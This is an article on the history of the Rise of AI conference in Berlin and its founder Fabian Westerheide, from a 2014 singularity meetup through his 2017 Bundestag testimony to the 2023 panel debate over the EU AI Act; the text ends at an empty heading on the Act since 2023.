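# Fabian Westerheide and the Rise of AI conference in Berlin

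## From a discussion group on the singularity to a conference, 2014 to 2017

Rise of AI is a yearly conference on artificial intelligence in Berlin. Fabian Westerheide, an investor and author, started it as a small discussion group and has run it with his wife, Veronika Westerheide, since 2016. Today about 300 founders, investors, researchers and officials meet for a day in May, and others can watch a free live stream. In the first years, speakers asked whether machines would overtake people. By its tenth anniversary in 2026, the conference was advertising debates on regulation, competitiveness and technological sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to build and run key technology without depending on American or Chinese suppliers.

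### The host and his interests

Westerheide studied business in Münster and St. Gallen, worked at several technology companies and sold a start-up of his own. According to his biography on the conference site, Rise of AI's *Fabian Westerheide*, he has invested in AI companies since 2014 through Asgard Capital, the investment arm of his family's holding company. He is also a founding partner of the investor AI Fund and wrote the book *The AI Nation*. He founded and heads AI for Humans GmbH, which advises public bodies and large corporations. The ticketing site Eventbrite names the company as the conference's organiser. Its profile there, Eventbrite's *AI for Humans GmbH*, lists the European Commission, the German parliament and the Chinese technology ministry among the institutions he advises.

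The host of Rise of AI therefore invests in the industry that he convenes. The organisers state on the conference's website that they "advise and invest" in that industry as well as running the event. An investor who hosts the founders' yearly gathering meets companies early, and he gains when law and public opinion favour them, so he is an interested party when he says what the industry needs. The organisers are also the main source for the conference's early history, including most of the attendance figures below.

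### Three terms

*Narrow AI* is good at one kind of task but cannot apply that skill to others. In *The state of AI in 2015*, HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, gave examples from the time of the group's first meeting: programs that learned a user's search preferences, won at chess or parked a car. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can learn and do any intellectual task that a person can. HIIG repeated an estimate from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 writing that AGI was about 30 years off.

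The *singularity* is a supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and then improves itself faster than people can follow. The usual argument for it starts with AGI, a machine that can do all intellectual work. Such a machine can also design machines, so it designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and each step takes less time than the last. The argument depends heavily on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. If the next one gets harder instead, progress may continue for a long time without ever becoming too fast for people to follow.

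People use the word more loosely than that. Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018) credits the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge with coining it in 1993. Vinge used it to mean "the rise, via technology, of superhuman intelligence", and said he would be surprised if that had not happened by 2030. Hahn (2023), in *Rise of AI*, a report on the conference for the German technology site heise, used a weaker definition still, neural networks with human-like abilities that are partly superior to people. Whether the singularity lies ahead depends on the definition. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) rejected this claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Andreas Dengel of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), whose scientists have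 often spoken at Rise of AI, also rejected it in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, calling Altman's picture deceptive and warning against the hype.

### Ten people at c-base

In 2014 Westerheide, a reader of science fiction since childhood, wondered whether the singularity was close and wanted like-minded people to discuss it with. He started a meetup group on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. That December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates gave similar warnings. Berlin had at least one other such group, "Singularity meets Self-Improvement", which held an evening announced as Meetup's *The Prediction Games*. Guests were to write their forecasts for the years from 2014 to the singularity on a paper scroll.

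According to the history on Rise of AI's website, ten people came to the first meeting in early 2015, at the Berlin hackers' club c-base. They decided to invite more people next time, along with experts who might have answers.

### The two evenings of 2016

Westerheide called the first public evening "the Singularity might be closer than you think". Danko Nikolic, Ehssan Dariani, Jan Klauck, Samim Winiger and Ronnie Vuine spoke about AI, posthumanism and science fiction. Nikolic had spent years on brain research at a Max Planck institute, and his Rise of AI speaker profile, *Prof. Dr. Danko Nikolic*, describes him as an opponent of the idea that a singularity is coming. He thought the scientific evidence was strongly against it, and the rapid spread of fear about a rogue superintelligence worried him more.

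The second evening, "Human coexistence with Machines", took place on 18 August 2016 at Betahaus, a co-working space. On the events site Meetup, Westerheide offered 100 seats, by invitation only, and told guests to eat beforehand because there might be no food. He scheduled twenty minutes for his own welcome and introduction, then nearly an hour for each of two speakers.

Anish Mohammed, who had worked as a doctor, a bioinformatician and a cryptographer, spoke first. His abstract was more about the path to the singularity than its arrival. He proposed to look at the design of ethical algorithms, which he thought might help to produce more general AI, and then at brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine. These interfaces raise two problems long before anyone lives entirely on a computer. One is privacy, since a device that picks up thoughts can pass them on. The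 other is authenticity, which Mohammed raised in his title, "How Authentic Are Thoughts?" If a machine can also feed signals into a person's brain, she may no longer be able to tell which thoughts are her own.

Trent McConaghy, an AI researcher with a doctorate in electrical engineering, followed with "Reflections of a Recovering Bio-Narcissist on the Singularity (Or, Why Elon is Wrong)". He had founded his first AI company twelve years earlier and was also building blockchain software. The abstract on Meetup sets out a complete argument.

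McConaghy started with the singularity he considered most likely, in which an AI "wakes up", and the forces pushing towards it, such as Google's business plan. He then discussed OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found less than a year earlier. Its approach, as he read it, assumed that people can either regulate AI or build a friendly one that reliably acts for their good. He thought this assumption was mistaken, in which case OpenAI would speed AI up without giving any real protection, and might leave humanity worse off.

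McConaghy argued that if nobody can prevent the event, people should try to save patterns of intelligence, which he considered the essence of humanity, rather than biology. These patterns, like software, could run on other material. He expected that within 100 years, by whatever route, most intelligent beings would be thought patterns on silicon. He thought an awakened AI could even be called the next stage of humanity's evolution, but admitted that this outcome was hard to like because the thought patterns of people now alive would not continue. He therefore preferred two other routes on which they would.

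He called the first the "Em scenario", after brain emulations. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes these as fine-grained software copies of human brains. The second, "BW++", appears to stand for more bandwidth between brain and computer. McConaghy's later slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describe such a route in steps. At first the narrow connection holds everything back. As it widens, the silicon part of a person's mind grows to equal the biological part and then far exceed it. Finally, market forces and the risk from AI push the person to drop the biological part altogether, though McConaghy writes that "it's all still you".

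The 2016 abstract gives no reasons for its claim that regulation and friendly AI will fail. McConaghy gave some in February 2024 on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 222*). He argued that a slowdown works only if everyone joins it, because a single defector could come to dominate the rest, and that neither America nor China will take that chance. He added that a delay leaves the original problem unsolved. On friendliness, he compared people facing a superintelligence to ants facing people, and said that it might respect people's rights but nothing guarantees that it will.

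That last claim is weaker than the 2016 claim. McConaghy said on The Jim Rutt Show that the chance of a superintelligence respecting human rights might be 10 per cent or 90 per cent, and that nobody knows. If the odds are that uncertain, safety research might change them, so "no guarantee" is a poor reason to give up on it. The argument from competition also weakens the case for his own remedy. If competition is strong enough to defeat every attempt at regulation, it should also be strong enough to remove whatever is slow or costly to run in a merged mind. That would most likely be the human-derived part, and his slides already describe the market discarding the brain.

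The obvious objection, though, is about identity. If a laboratory copies a woman's brain into software, the copy has her pattern, but she will still grow old and die, and it would be small comfort to her that the pattern goes on. McConaghy's bandwidth route partly answers this objection, because the change is gradual and there are never two of her. That makes it the better of his two options. It is also the one most exposed to Mohammed's worry, since a connection wide enough to share her thinking with a machine could also let someone read her thoughts, and perhaps alter them.

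McConaghy's premises also don't fully explain his preference for emulation or a merger. If patterns of intelligence are what matters in humanity, an awakened AI has them too, and nothing would be lost if it succeeded humanity. To prefer emulation or a merger, one must also believe that patterns with a human history matter in particular. McConaghy does believe this, and in 2024 he called it something worth fighting for. But it is a separate commitment, and a person who holds it may reasonably think that having a body matters too.

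### Veronika Westerheide and the first conference

Rise of AI says that the waiting list for the two evenings had more than 2,000 people on it, and that Westerheide realised demand had outgrown his skills as an organiser. He asked for help from Veronika Westerheide, who had ten years' experience of events. They had met when she was organising meetings of chief executives for Team Europe, a Berlin company, and she had since set up her own agency. She became co-founder and chief operating officer of the conference.

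They held the first full Rise of AI conference in 2017 at the Technikmuseum, Berlin's museum of technology. It had 350 guests, several times the August audience but less than a fifth of the reported waiting list. Either the hall was too small or many people on the list were only mildly interested.

The clearest record of how Westerheide framed the subject in this period is an undated TEDxHeidelberg talk, *AI is eating our world*, given once the conference had become annual. According to its description, he began with the coexistence of people and intelligent machines. The machines would take over jobs and then challenge human thinking, art and culture, and superintelligence and the singularity would follow. The talk took up the themes of the two 2016 evenings in reverse order, with the nearer-term one first. In 2017 he also set out his views in written answers for the Bundestag, the German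 parliament.

### The editions to 2026

The figures in this table are the organisers' own unless it names another source. A dash means that they give no figure or venue.

| Year | Form | Venue in Berlin | On site | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Private meeting | c-base | 10 | none |
| 2016 | First evening | – | – | recordings |
| 2016 | Second evening, August | Betahaus | 100 seats (Meetup) | – |
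| 2017 | Conference | Technikmuseum | 350 | recordings |
| 2018 | Conference, three stages | Hauptstadtrepräsentanz | 650 | recordings |
| 2019 | Conference, four stages | – | 800 | recordings |
| 2020 | Hybrid summit, November | – | – (2,000 planned before Covid-19) | 1,800 |
| 2021 | Online interviews only | – | none | – |
| 2022 | Hybrid conference, June | – | 160 | over 900 |
| 2023 | Hybrid conference, May | – | 223 (Hahn: 230) | over 1,000 (Hahn: about 1,300) |
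| 2024 | Hybrid conference | – | 300 | 1,600 |
| 2025 | Hybrid conference | – | over 300 | about 1,400 |
| 2026 | Hybrid conference, May | Humboldt Carré | 300 places | free stream, no count |

The venue for 2026 comes from a notice on the European Union's data portal, data.europa.eu. Other attendance counts exist for some years, including 17 people for the 2015 meeting and 700 guests for 2018. Rise of AI itself offered 300 places for 2026 but stated further down the same page that it limits the number of participants to 200. These differences are too small to change the overall trend. In-person attendance peaked in 2019 and has not returned to half that level since the pandemic. In 2024, fewer people came to Berlin than in 2017 and fewer watched online than in 2020, so the "record success" that Rise of AI claims for that year can only refer to the combined total.

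Accounts of the founding year also differ. The short account that Rise of AI still gives on its page for the next edition, in May 2027, merges events from two years by having ten people discuss the singularity in 2014. The longer history places only Westerheide's question and the founding of the meetup group in 2014, and puts the ten people at c-base in early 2015.

The number of editions depends on whether the two evenings in 2016 count separately. Hahn called 2023 the eighth edition, which is correct if they do and if 2021, when there was no conference, is left out. By that count, 2026 was the eleventh. Rise of AI called it the tenth, which is correct if the two evenings count as one.

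## General AI, ethics and the race with America and China, 2017 to 2022

Westerheide's *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Künstliche Intelligenz“ des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (2017) is the fullest early statement of his views. It contains his written answers to the Bundestag's committee on digital policy, which held a hearing on AI on 22 March 2017. He answered fourteen of the committee's seventeen questions. One he left unanswered was whether the human body would merge with technology, although he had hosted an evening on much the same subject seven months earlier.

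### From narrow AI to general AI

Westerheide described AI as developing in stages. He placed all existing systems, including those that drove cars, traded shares or answered emails, at the narrow stage, with AGI as the next. He first defined AGI as an AI that has human-like intelligence and can interact with people. To check for it, he suggested the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person chatting with it, unseen, takes it for a human. In his next answer he described AGI differently, as a system that can think abstractly and teach itself from small amounts of data, like an ambitious person who picks up new skills.

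These are separate abilities. Chatbots can now pass for people in a typed conversation, but their developers trained them on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Westerheide, however, had told the committee that AI's dependence on large amounts of data was shrinking every month.

His love of science fiction also appears in the parliamentary record. He listed the Voight-Kampff polygraph, which exposes androids in the film *Blade Runner*, among the tests for telling people from machines, and did not mention that it is fictional.

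### Values, harm and oversight

His political argument began with how developers make AI systems. He wrote that they no longer just program an AI but train it, and for "train" he used the German word for bringing up a child. How well the AI turns out therefore depends on the data and on the company's cultural values. Since most applications came from America and China, he argued, Europeans could only choose which of those two countries' values their machines would reflect. He asked the members of parliament whether they wanted to live in a world where their car thinks Chinese and their phone stands for American values.

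This is hard to reconcile with his answer on democracy, where he argued that every human expert is corruptible, because experts want security, power and luxury, whereas machines are neutral towards data and have no political opinions. Yet he also wrote there that people train AI systems and influence them politically. The two claims are compatible only if "neutral" means that a machine has nothing to gain. Such a machine can still favour one side, just as a judge who takes no bribes may have learned prejudices from her teachers. His example gives his argument little support. He said that AI systems had correctly forecast the American election of 2016 while many human analysts were wrong, but he named no system, and the best-known statistical forecasts had favoured Hillary Clinton.

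The committee also asked which ethical norms were fundamental, and gave "do not harm" as an example. Westerheide replied that it would make sense to give machines such a principle now rather than in ten years, but claimed, wrongly, that nobody was working towards it. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers had discussed at a conference in California. Two of the 23 principles are that AI systems should be safe throughout their working lives and that designers should make sure highly autonomous systems act in line with human values. A few lines later, Westerheide himself named OpenAI and a British initiative on AI ethics that involved Stephen Hawking, Oxford and Cambridge. He also recommended *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a book largely about how to keep a very capable machine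 from doing harm.

It would have been easier to defend the narrower claim that the Asilomar principles were not legally binding. His own account of training also points to a technical difficulty. A programmer can write a rule into ordinary software, but someone who trains a system has to teach it the rule through examples or feedback, and cannot be certain that it has learned that rule and not another one that fits the same examples.

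Westerheide thought democratic oversight would be difficult because private companies and armed forces controlled most of the systems and did not publish their source code. The systems were also opaque, and he compared their inner workings to thoughts in a person's head, which nobody else can perceive. A parliament can force companies to disclose their code, but legislation cannot remove the opacity, because even the developers of a trained system may not know why it gave a particular answer.

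When asked, Westerheide supported a European AI agency for impact assessments and technical safety, and he considered national regulation inadequate. He also wanted a European initiative, modelled on OpenAI, to look after the research, development and operation of AI and influence it for the better. The AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, is closer to the agency than to the initiative. Under the EU AI Act, it supervises the makers of general-purpose models, including the safety of the most powerful ones. But it is a department of the Commission, not a separate agency, and national authorities enforce much of the Act. It supports European AI development but is not a laboratory like OpenAI.

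### Companies and jobs

To answer the committee's question about Germany's position, Westerheide compared the number of AI firms in different countries. He put the United States at about 1,000, Britain at 200, Germany at 100, France at 60 and the rest of the EU at 300. China's number was unknown but, he thought, surely comparable to America's. By his count, Germany was therefore fourth, with a tenth as many firms as the United States.

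He gave no source for these figures, and they can be read more favourably than he read them. America had about four times as many people as Germany, so it had roughly two and a half times as many AI firms per head. The EU, which still included Britain, had 660 firms by his count, about two thirds of the American total. Such counts also depend heavily on what qualifies as an AI company. Two years later, appliedAI's *German AI Startup Landscape (2019)* listed 214 German start-ups, chosen from more than 1,000 companies. The appliedAI Institute's *German AI Startup Landscape (2025)* listed 935. Comparing these two lists is a more reliable way to measure growth than comparing either with his 100, since he may have counted differently.

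Westerheide wanted more capital for the AI industry, more support for university research, closer cooperation between scientists and start-ups, and open data. He complained that German corporations bought results from institutes such as DFKI and then didn't use them. He proposed that researchers pass their results to start-ups, which would build products and test the market. Large firms could later invest in the start-ups or buy them. Early investors in start-ups make much of their money when a large firm buys one, so he was recommending to parliament an arrangement that his own business depended on. The advice may still be sound, and he could point to the many American technology companies that had grown this way.

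He was less consistent about jobs. He expected machines to take over simple work first, and thought Germany had less to fear than other industrial countries because its people were well educated. In his next answer, he listed some thirty threatened occupations, including surgeons, lawyers, teachers and software developers, and wrote that the effect did not depend on education, which, if right, means that German schooling offers little protection.

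Westerheide wrote that automation makes each employee more productive, so companies hire fewer people after some time, even though no machine takes over a whole job. He considered this good for humanity because people would have to work less for their prosperity. But he thought it would require changes to taxes and welfare, since income would come more from owning companies than from labour. The car industry worried him most. He cited estimates that if cars drove themselves, people could keep their present mobility with a seventh of the vehicles, which would also ruin many suppliers.

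He thought people would keep the work of advising and deciding, since somebody has to tell a machine what to calculate. This holds for narrow AI, but is much less obvious for AGI, which he had described to the same committee as the next stage, a system that teaches itself new skills.

### The conference turns to industry

The fourth edition took place on 17 May 2018. In their description, preserved in University of Twente's *Rise of AI 2018* (2018), the organisers promised a day for experts, decision-makers and "game-changers" to network and learn about AI, and did not mention the singularity. A keynote that day compared AI in China, America and Europe, according to an SAP employee who spoke at the 2018 conference and returned the following year.

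The titles and topic labels of Westerheide's own talks changed at about the same time. Rise of AI lists twelve of his talks on its website. "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity" comes directly after the talks of 2016, and "AI Has Finally Arrived" probably belongs to 2018, judging by its place in the list. The organisers labelled both "AGI and the future of intelligence", as they did his earlier talks. "The State of AI in 2019" is the first without that label, and is instead listed under geopolitics and sovereignty, policy and regulation, and start-ups and venture capital. The change is consistent with what the SAP employee saw that year, though labels are only a rough guide to the content of a twenty-minute talk.

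SAP's *My Second Rise of AI Conference* (2019) describes the edition of 16 May 2019 and is the most detailed account of any early edition by someone outside the organising team. Hans Uszkoreit, a scientific director at DFKI, compared China, America and Europe. He quoted Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former Google executive, who had left Europe out of his account of the AI competition because he doubted that it could even come third. Uszkoreit said that China had overtaken both America and Europe in the number of research papers, but that American and European papers were of higher quality, judging by the conferences that accepted them and the prizes they won. He suspected that many researchers went for easy results for quick fame and money. Europe, he said, led in basic research but worked quietly and left American firms to make the products.

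This answers a different claim from Lee's, because Lee, as an investor, was awarding medals for companies and products. Uszkoreit more or less agreed with him about those, saying that Europe paid for expensive basic research while others earned money from it, though he named SAP as a European company that brought AI to businesses. He also pointed out that researchers move between countries and write papers together, so it is hard to call a result purely American, European or Chinese. That is a fair point, but it weakens his own ranking as much as anyone else's.

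Dagmar Monett argued in her talk that researchers need shared definitions to document their work, understand each other's and build on it. Her example was her own thesis on "model configuration", now called hyperparameter optimisation, the choice of settings that a developer fixes before training starts. A newcomer who searches for the modern name will not find the older work. The attendee added his own complaint about buzzwords and hype. He also recalled someone, he guessed Westerheide in his keynote, saying that one now had to be loud and oversell to attract talent and investors.

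Christian Guttmann, who had been asked for a TED-style talk, gave the forecast that people were most likely to remember. He said that AI would remove 75 million jobs and create 133 million by 2022. Both numbers match a forecast that the World Economic Forum had published in 2018 after surveying large employers. Nobody can check them directly, because no statistical office counts jobs by whether a machine created or removed them. The pandemic then hid any effect. The International Labour Organization estimated that the working hours lost in 2020 were equal to 255 million full-time jobs. The Forum's next forecast, in October 2020, was for 85 million jobs lost and 97 million created by 2025, which reduced the expected net gain from 58 million to 12 million.

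Guttmann also said that his children, then under five, would probably never learn to drive, which won't be known for some years. He correctly predicted that the next big thing would be AI agents working in teams.

With hindsight, the most important technical talk was Jakob Uszkoreit's. Uszkoreit, the son of Hans Uszkoreit, led a Google research team in Berlin and had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. He spoke about self-supervised learning, in which developers hide part of the data and train a system to predict it from the rest, instead of paying people to label the data. He showed systems that coloured in a video after seeing a single frame in colour, and said that Google already used BERT, a language model trained this way. Without the need for labels, developers could train on almost any text on the internet, which is how they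 later built foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many uses. On a crowded side stage the same day, Pascal Weinberger said that future algorithms would work with smaller data sets.

Westerheide closed the conference with an appeal to raise awareness of AI "as AI itself rises". He told his guests to go to the industries where the German economy was strong but also had its biggest problems, such as machine engineering and car-making. He made the same argument to Schmeiss, a researcher at HIIG, the Berlin internet institute. "We are gambling with our future in Germany", he said in *The German AI startup landscape* (Schmeiss, 2019), because too few AI firms were developing solutions for the country's existing industries. In 2017 he had described the car industry as the greatest risk to German prosperity, but two years later he was sending AI founders there to look for customers.

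Ethics remained a smaller part of the event. Guests in 2019 could tour a "Digital Ethic Center" that Deutsche Telekom had just opened in Berlin. The tour was one of the side events that Rise of AI (2019) arranged with partner companies. Deutsche Telekom also owned the conference venue.

### The summit and the online talks

The organisers had planned the next conference for May 2020, but because of the pandemic they held a two-day summit in November instead, partly online. In the programme abstract for his keynote, *The Next Decade of AI* (Swapcard, 2020), Westerheide wrote that AI had gone from a technical tool to a matter of strategy, regulation, ethical discussion and industry.

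A reporter from the German broadcaster DW was struck by how many people on the attendee list came from banks, health insurers and venture capital firms. DW's *How to make money with AI in 2030* (2020) contains the fullest record of a Westerheide opening from these years. He called the current boom "old ideas, new execution, and new capital". He said the ideas dated from the 1960s to the 1980s, but there was now more data, more computing power and, above all, more money. He called the capital flowing into AI "unprecedented" and put it at 130 billion for China, 20 billion for the European Union and 5 billion for Germany, in two instalments.

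In 2017 Westerheide had asked parliament for more capital and a European agency. By 2020 he welcomed the public funding but complained about the regulators and the conditions attached to it. He said the future of AI would be "regulated, painful, not so sexy", as it usually is when public administrations hand out funds, but that the funds would not dry up, so anyone in AI should stay in it. The DW reporter pointed out that Westerheide had a vested interest as head of an investment firm, and found him and other speakers "positively angry" at the slow pace of European politics.

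Hans Uszkoreit had also lost patience. He had defended Europe's research in 2019, but now called himself "extremely pessimistic". He still saw Europe ahead in manufacturing and in AI for businesses, but behind in internet services, consumer electronics and finance. He blamed fear, arrogance and a reluctance to risk money on early research and start-ups. By his count, the European Commission's white paper on AI had twenty pages of rules and four about action. He thought Europe should care more about saving lives than about protecting data, and said people in China felt safer with their government's coronavirus app. DW recorded no answer from him on whether they had much choice about using it or could safely have objected, which matters a good deal to that comparison.

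Dorothee Bär, the German government's commissioner for digital affairs, spoke after the two men and kept to her script. When the reporter asked her afterwards whether Westerheide was right about a painful future, she said she sometimes felt the same way. She also said, "The catchword is technological sovereignty," a phrase the conference later used in its advertising.

Chris Boos, head of the German AI company Arago, was the bluntest. He said that machines could already do 80 per cent of what people do, apart from language and risky innovation, and that industry bosses who accepted this replied with a twenty-year plan. People worried about machines taking over, he said, "but that's not the problem". He was concerned that whoever moved first would take the profits. Ten people had once met at c-base because they thought that machines taking over might well be the problem. Boos was right that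 the economic change would not wait twenty years, but the speed of a technology doesn't show that it is under control, and if anything leaves less time to find out.

Rise of AI continued to discuss the older questions in a series of online talks, which it ran alongside the summit and in place of a conference in 2021. Most were conversations between Westerheide and one guest. The economist Robin Hanson discussed *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of brain emulations, the scenario that Trent McConaghy had recommended at Betahaus in 2016. Mario Brandenburg, a member of the Bundestag for the Free Democrats, agreed to answer "what if" questions from the audience, such as what would happen if people could upload themselves or machines had citizens' rights.

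Other guests were to discuss matters that Westerheide had raised with the committee in 2017. He planned to talk with Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations about how different countries approached military AI and why Europe had no common strategy. The Commission's white paper had left out military uses. Damian Boeselager, a member of the European Parliament, was to speak about "Europe's fight for control over data and AI" and what the EU's data strategy would mean for AI companies. The machine-learning professor Kristian Kersting's topics included "moral choice machines", and Beril Sirmacek, who had spoken at the 2018 conference, was to explain how developers could make black-box AI systems understandable. These details come from the organisers' announcements, which show the subjects Westerheide chose but not what anyone concluded.

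About eight of the twenty talks covered business. Guests explained how to start an AI company, how to use AI in factories and, in one case, how to build "a money printing machine" that trades currencies while its owner sleeps. Even the announcement for that talk listed inequality and basic income as topics.

### The return in June 2022

The conference came back to Berlin on 8 June 2022, with more than thirty speakers on two stages. AI.Hamburg (2022), an organisation that promotes AI in Hamburg, announced that the conference would "return to its roots". It did so in format, since guests could attend in person only by invitation, as at Betahaus six years earlier. Rise of AI's *It was a Family Reunion* (2022) describes the day as a reunion.

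The subjects were more mixed. "Is AI evil?" and a talk on the fastest way of computing all possible metaverses, and what follows for physics and philosophy, would have suited the first evenings. Another session covered the challenges of the European AI ecosystem, the organisers' word for the region's companies, investors, researchers and officials, and one was titled "AI is happening now, deal with it or die". Westerheide's opening was probably the talk that Rise of AI lists as "Opening: Global AI Strategy", labelled ethics, geopolitics and start-ups. The programme also had an item on large AI models "from a global perspective", less than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

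## ChatGPT and the dispute over the EU AI Act, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the following spring people who had never followed AI research were arguing about it. Rise of AI met on 10 May 2023, the day before two committees of the European Parliament voted on amendments to the draft EU AI Act. Marc Linstädter of GEFA Bank, who had attended for several years, told Hahn that the day had three themes: the Act, sustainability and the European AI ecosystem. He also noticed relief that AI was getting attention after many years as a niche for experts.

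### Westerheide's opening

Westerheide had half an hour, from ten o'clock, for "Welcome & State of AI 2023". The programme described the talk as an overview of the global AI landscape, with a review of what had happened and an outlook on the year's trends (Rise of AI, 2023). Hahn, who followed the conference online, writes that Westerheide opened and closed it with an overview of the past twelve months, in which the latest AI systems had made technical breakthroughs and language models had become widely known.

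Neither account attributes a thesis to him. In 2016 he had invited people to an evening called "the Singularity might be closer than you think". In 2023, when far more people were ready to take that claim seriously, he offered a survey of the field. He is not recorded as connecting the two moments, but Hahn did. She recalled the ten people at the first meeting and wrote that, after ChatGPT, such questions no longer seemed remote.

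Westerheide also told her that the couple's network had "grown enormously" through the German AI month, a series of about 80 events around the country that May. Veronika Westerheide had come up with the idea in 2019.

### Uszkoreit on foundation models

Hans Uszkoreit of DFKI spoke next, on "How Universal are Foundation Models?" He called these models "probability machines, not fact machines". A language model learns which words are likely to follow others, so it can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. He said the algorithms were not new but the approach was, and he called it "machine teaching". The training data matter most, because developers make the essential decisions in pre-training, the long first phase before anyone adapts the model to a particular task.

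He then showed a chart of the world's foundation models, with green dots for the European ones, such as BLOOM, and one light green dot for Germany, which stood for the models of the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha. Both colours were hard to find among the American and Chinese models. Many of the scientific papers had European authors, much as he had said in 2019. He thought it was not too late, but that Europe had no equivalent to Google, so its industry needed public money for supercomputers. He also backed LEAM, a project for large European AI models, and ended with "Act now!" According to his biography in Rise of AI's *Agenda* (2023), he had helped to start LEAM and sat on its steering board.

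His account of pre-training is the best argument for the project. If developers make the essential decisions during pre-training, Europeans who only adapt foreign models have no part in them. His account is also a good argument for regulating whoever does the pre-training, which was the main point in dispute in Brussels.

### Uses or models

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by what people use them for. Software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan counts as high-risk, and its makers have to meet stricter requirements, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so the draft exempted its developer from most duties. A start-up that built a recruitment tool on the model would have had to meet those duties instead.

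In 2022 the Council, which represents the member governments, wanted the original developers to have duties as well, and left the Commission to work out the details. A developer could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse.

The Parliament's committees took a stricter position, adopting their amendments on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, providers of foundation models would have to assess and reduce risks and register in an EU database. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have to disclose that the output came from AI, design the models not to generate illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. The full Parliament endorsed this position in June by 499 votes to 28, with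 93 abstentions (SCL, *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*, 2023).

### "Can Germany be a Technology Leader in AI?"

The organisers had announced three questions for the panel of this name, about technological leadership and how to get from thinking to action. None was about the Act, but the three speakers spent much of their time on it, and all of them criticised the draft.

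Kai Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who was closely involved in the amendments. "The Commission's starting point is utterly wrong," he said. He argued that a horizontal framework, meaning one set of rules for every sector and use, could not work. He complained that "AI" had become a buzzword for everything from the expert systems of past decades to the newest models. He said that lawmakers had not considered founders and small companies, who were left to comply on their own, and that the draft put generative AI in the highest risk category. He described the mood in the Parliament as fearful and hostile to technology.

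The last of his complaints about the draft did not apply to the text that the committees adopted the next day, which gave foundation models their own duties outside the high-risk list. His main objection is more serious, because a hospital and a bank do have different problems. But the usual alternative to a horizontal law is a separate law for each sector. A model that can write a medical letter, a credit report and a poem doesn't belong to any one sector, so separate laws would have suited the narrow AI of 2017 much better than ChatGPT.

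Jörg Bienert was president of the KI Bundesverband, the German AI Association, which represents AI companies and is a partner of the conference. He thought the Commission's original approach made sense because it divided specific applications into risk classes. He disliked the later addition of general-purpose AI, which brought extensive duties regardless of how the AI was used. He compared it to making a screw manufacturer meet the same quality criteria for all its screws, whether they were for an IKEA shelf or an aircraft wing. Start-ups and open-source projects would suffer most, he said, and he feared "the end of the AI ecosystem in Europe" if the Act came in such a sweeping form. He preferred flexible measures such as labels on AI-generated content. His main concern was technological sovereignty, so he wanted investment in the hardware to train large models.

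Jonas Andrulis, the head of Aleph Alpha, was the only panellist whose company trained large language models. He said that everyone agreed regulation was important, but that it could also be "dangerous" in the current situation. In his view, the focus on compliance got in the way of new ideas, and too many AI experts and managers were busy with regulation when they could have been building companies. He said that smaller firms needed partnerships to compete with corporations such as Microsoft, which had the capital to monopolise the technology. Since Europe was "not in pole position", he argued, more obstacles might leave it economically dependent on others. He found moralising and fear unhelpful, and said that people had reacted the same way to electricity, newspapers and cars. The car is an odd example for his argument, since governments require approval for every model and a licence for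 every driver, and Germany still became rich from making cars.

Nobody on the panel defended the draft, but the three wanted different laws. Zenner rejected the framework Bienert wanted to go back to, and Andrulis objected less to particular clauses than to the time and money compliance takes from a company with far richer competitors. Rise of AI's *News and Pressroom* describes Westerheide as a strong supporter of Aleph Alpha and its founder, Andrulis.

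### The case for duties on model makers

A month before the conference, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) had already countered Bienert's argument in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*. They argued that some harms come from the model itself, whatever it is later used for. A model may reproduce private phone numbers, medical documents or prejudices from its training data. A company that builds an application on the model usually cannot inspect those data, but the original developer can. The developer is also often a large corporation with the means to run tests, while its many customers are mostly smaller.

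The screw comparison fails because an aircraft builder can order screws of certified strength and test them before fitting them, even if, as Bienert rightly says, the screw maker cannot know where each one will end up. A start-up that rents a language model gets no such certificate unless somebody makes the developer provide one. If the developer has no duties, the start-up is responsible for faults it cannot see or repair, and start-ups were the companies Bienert wanted to protect. Gebru and colleagues criticised the Council's exemption for the same reason, since a disclaimer in the instructions would pass all responsibility to customers.

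The dispute intensified in November 2023, when Germany, France and Italy proposed to exempt foundation models and rely on codes of conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* presumed that the three governments were trying to protect Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart, Mistral. It argued that OpenAI and others treat their models as products by selling access to them, and that companies can ignore a voluntary code. It added that an association representing 45,000 small and medium-sized digital firms had objected to leaving the burden on application developers.

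That does not answer Andrulis's point about size, because the same paperwork costs Aleph Alpha a larger share of its money than it costs Microsoft. The Brussels think tank Bruegel proposed in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* that only the makers of "systemic" models should have the full set of duties. These firms tend to be larger and can afford to comply, and their mistakes affect far more people. Bruegel referred readers to Zenner's 2023 work, among others, for ways to tell which models are systemic.

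### The Act since 2023

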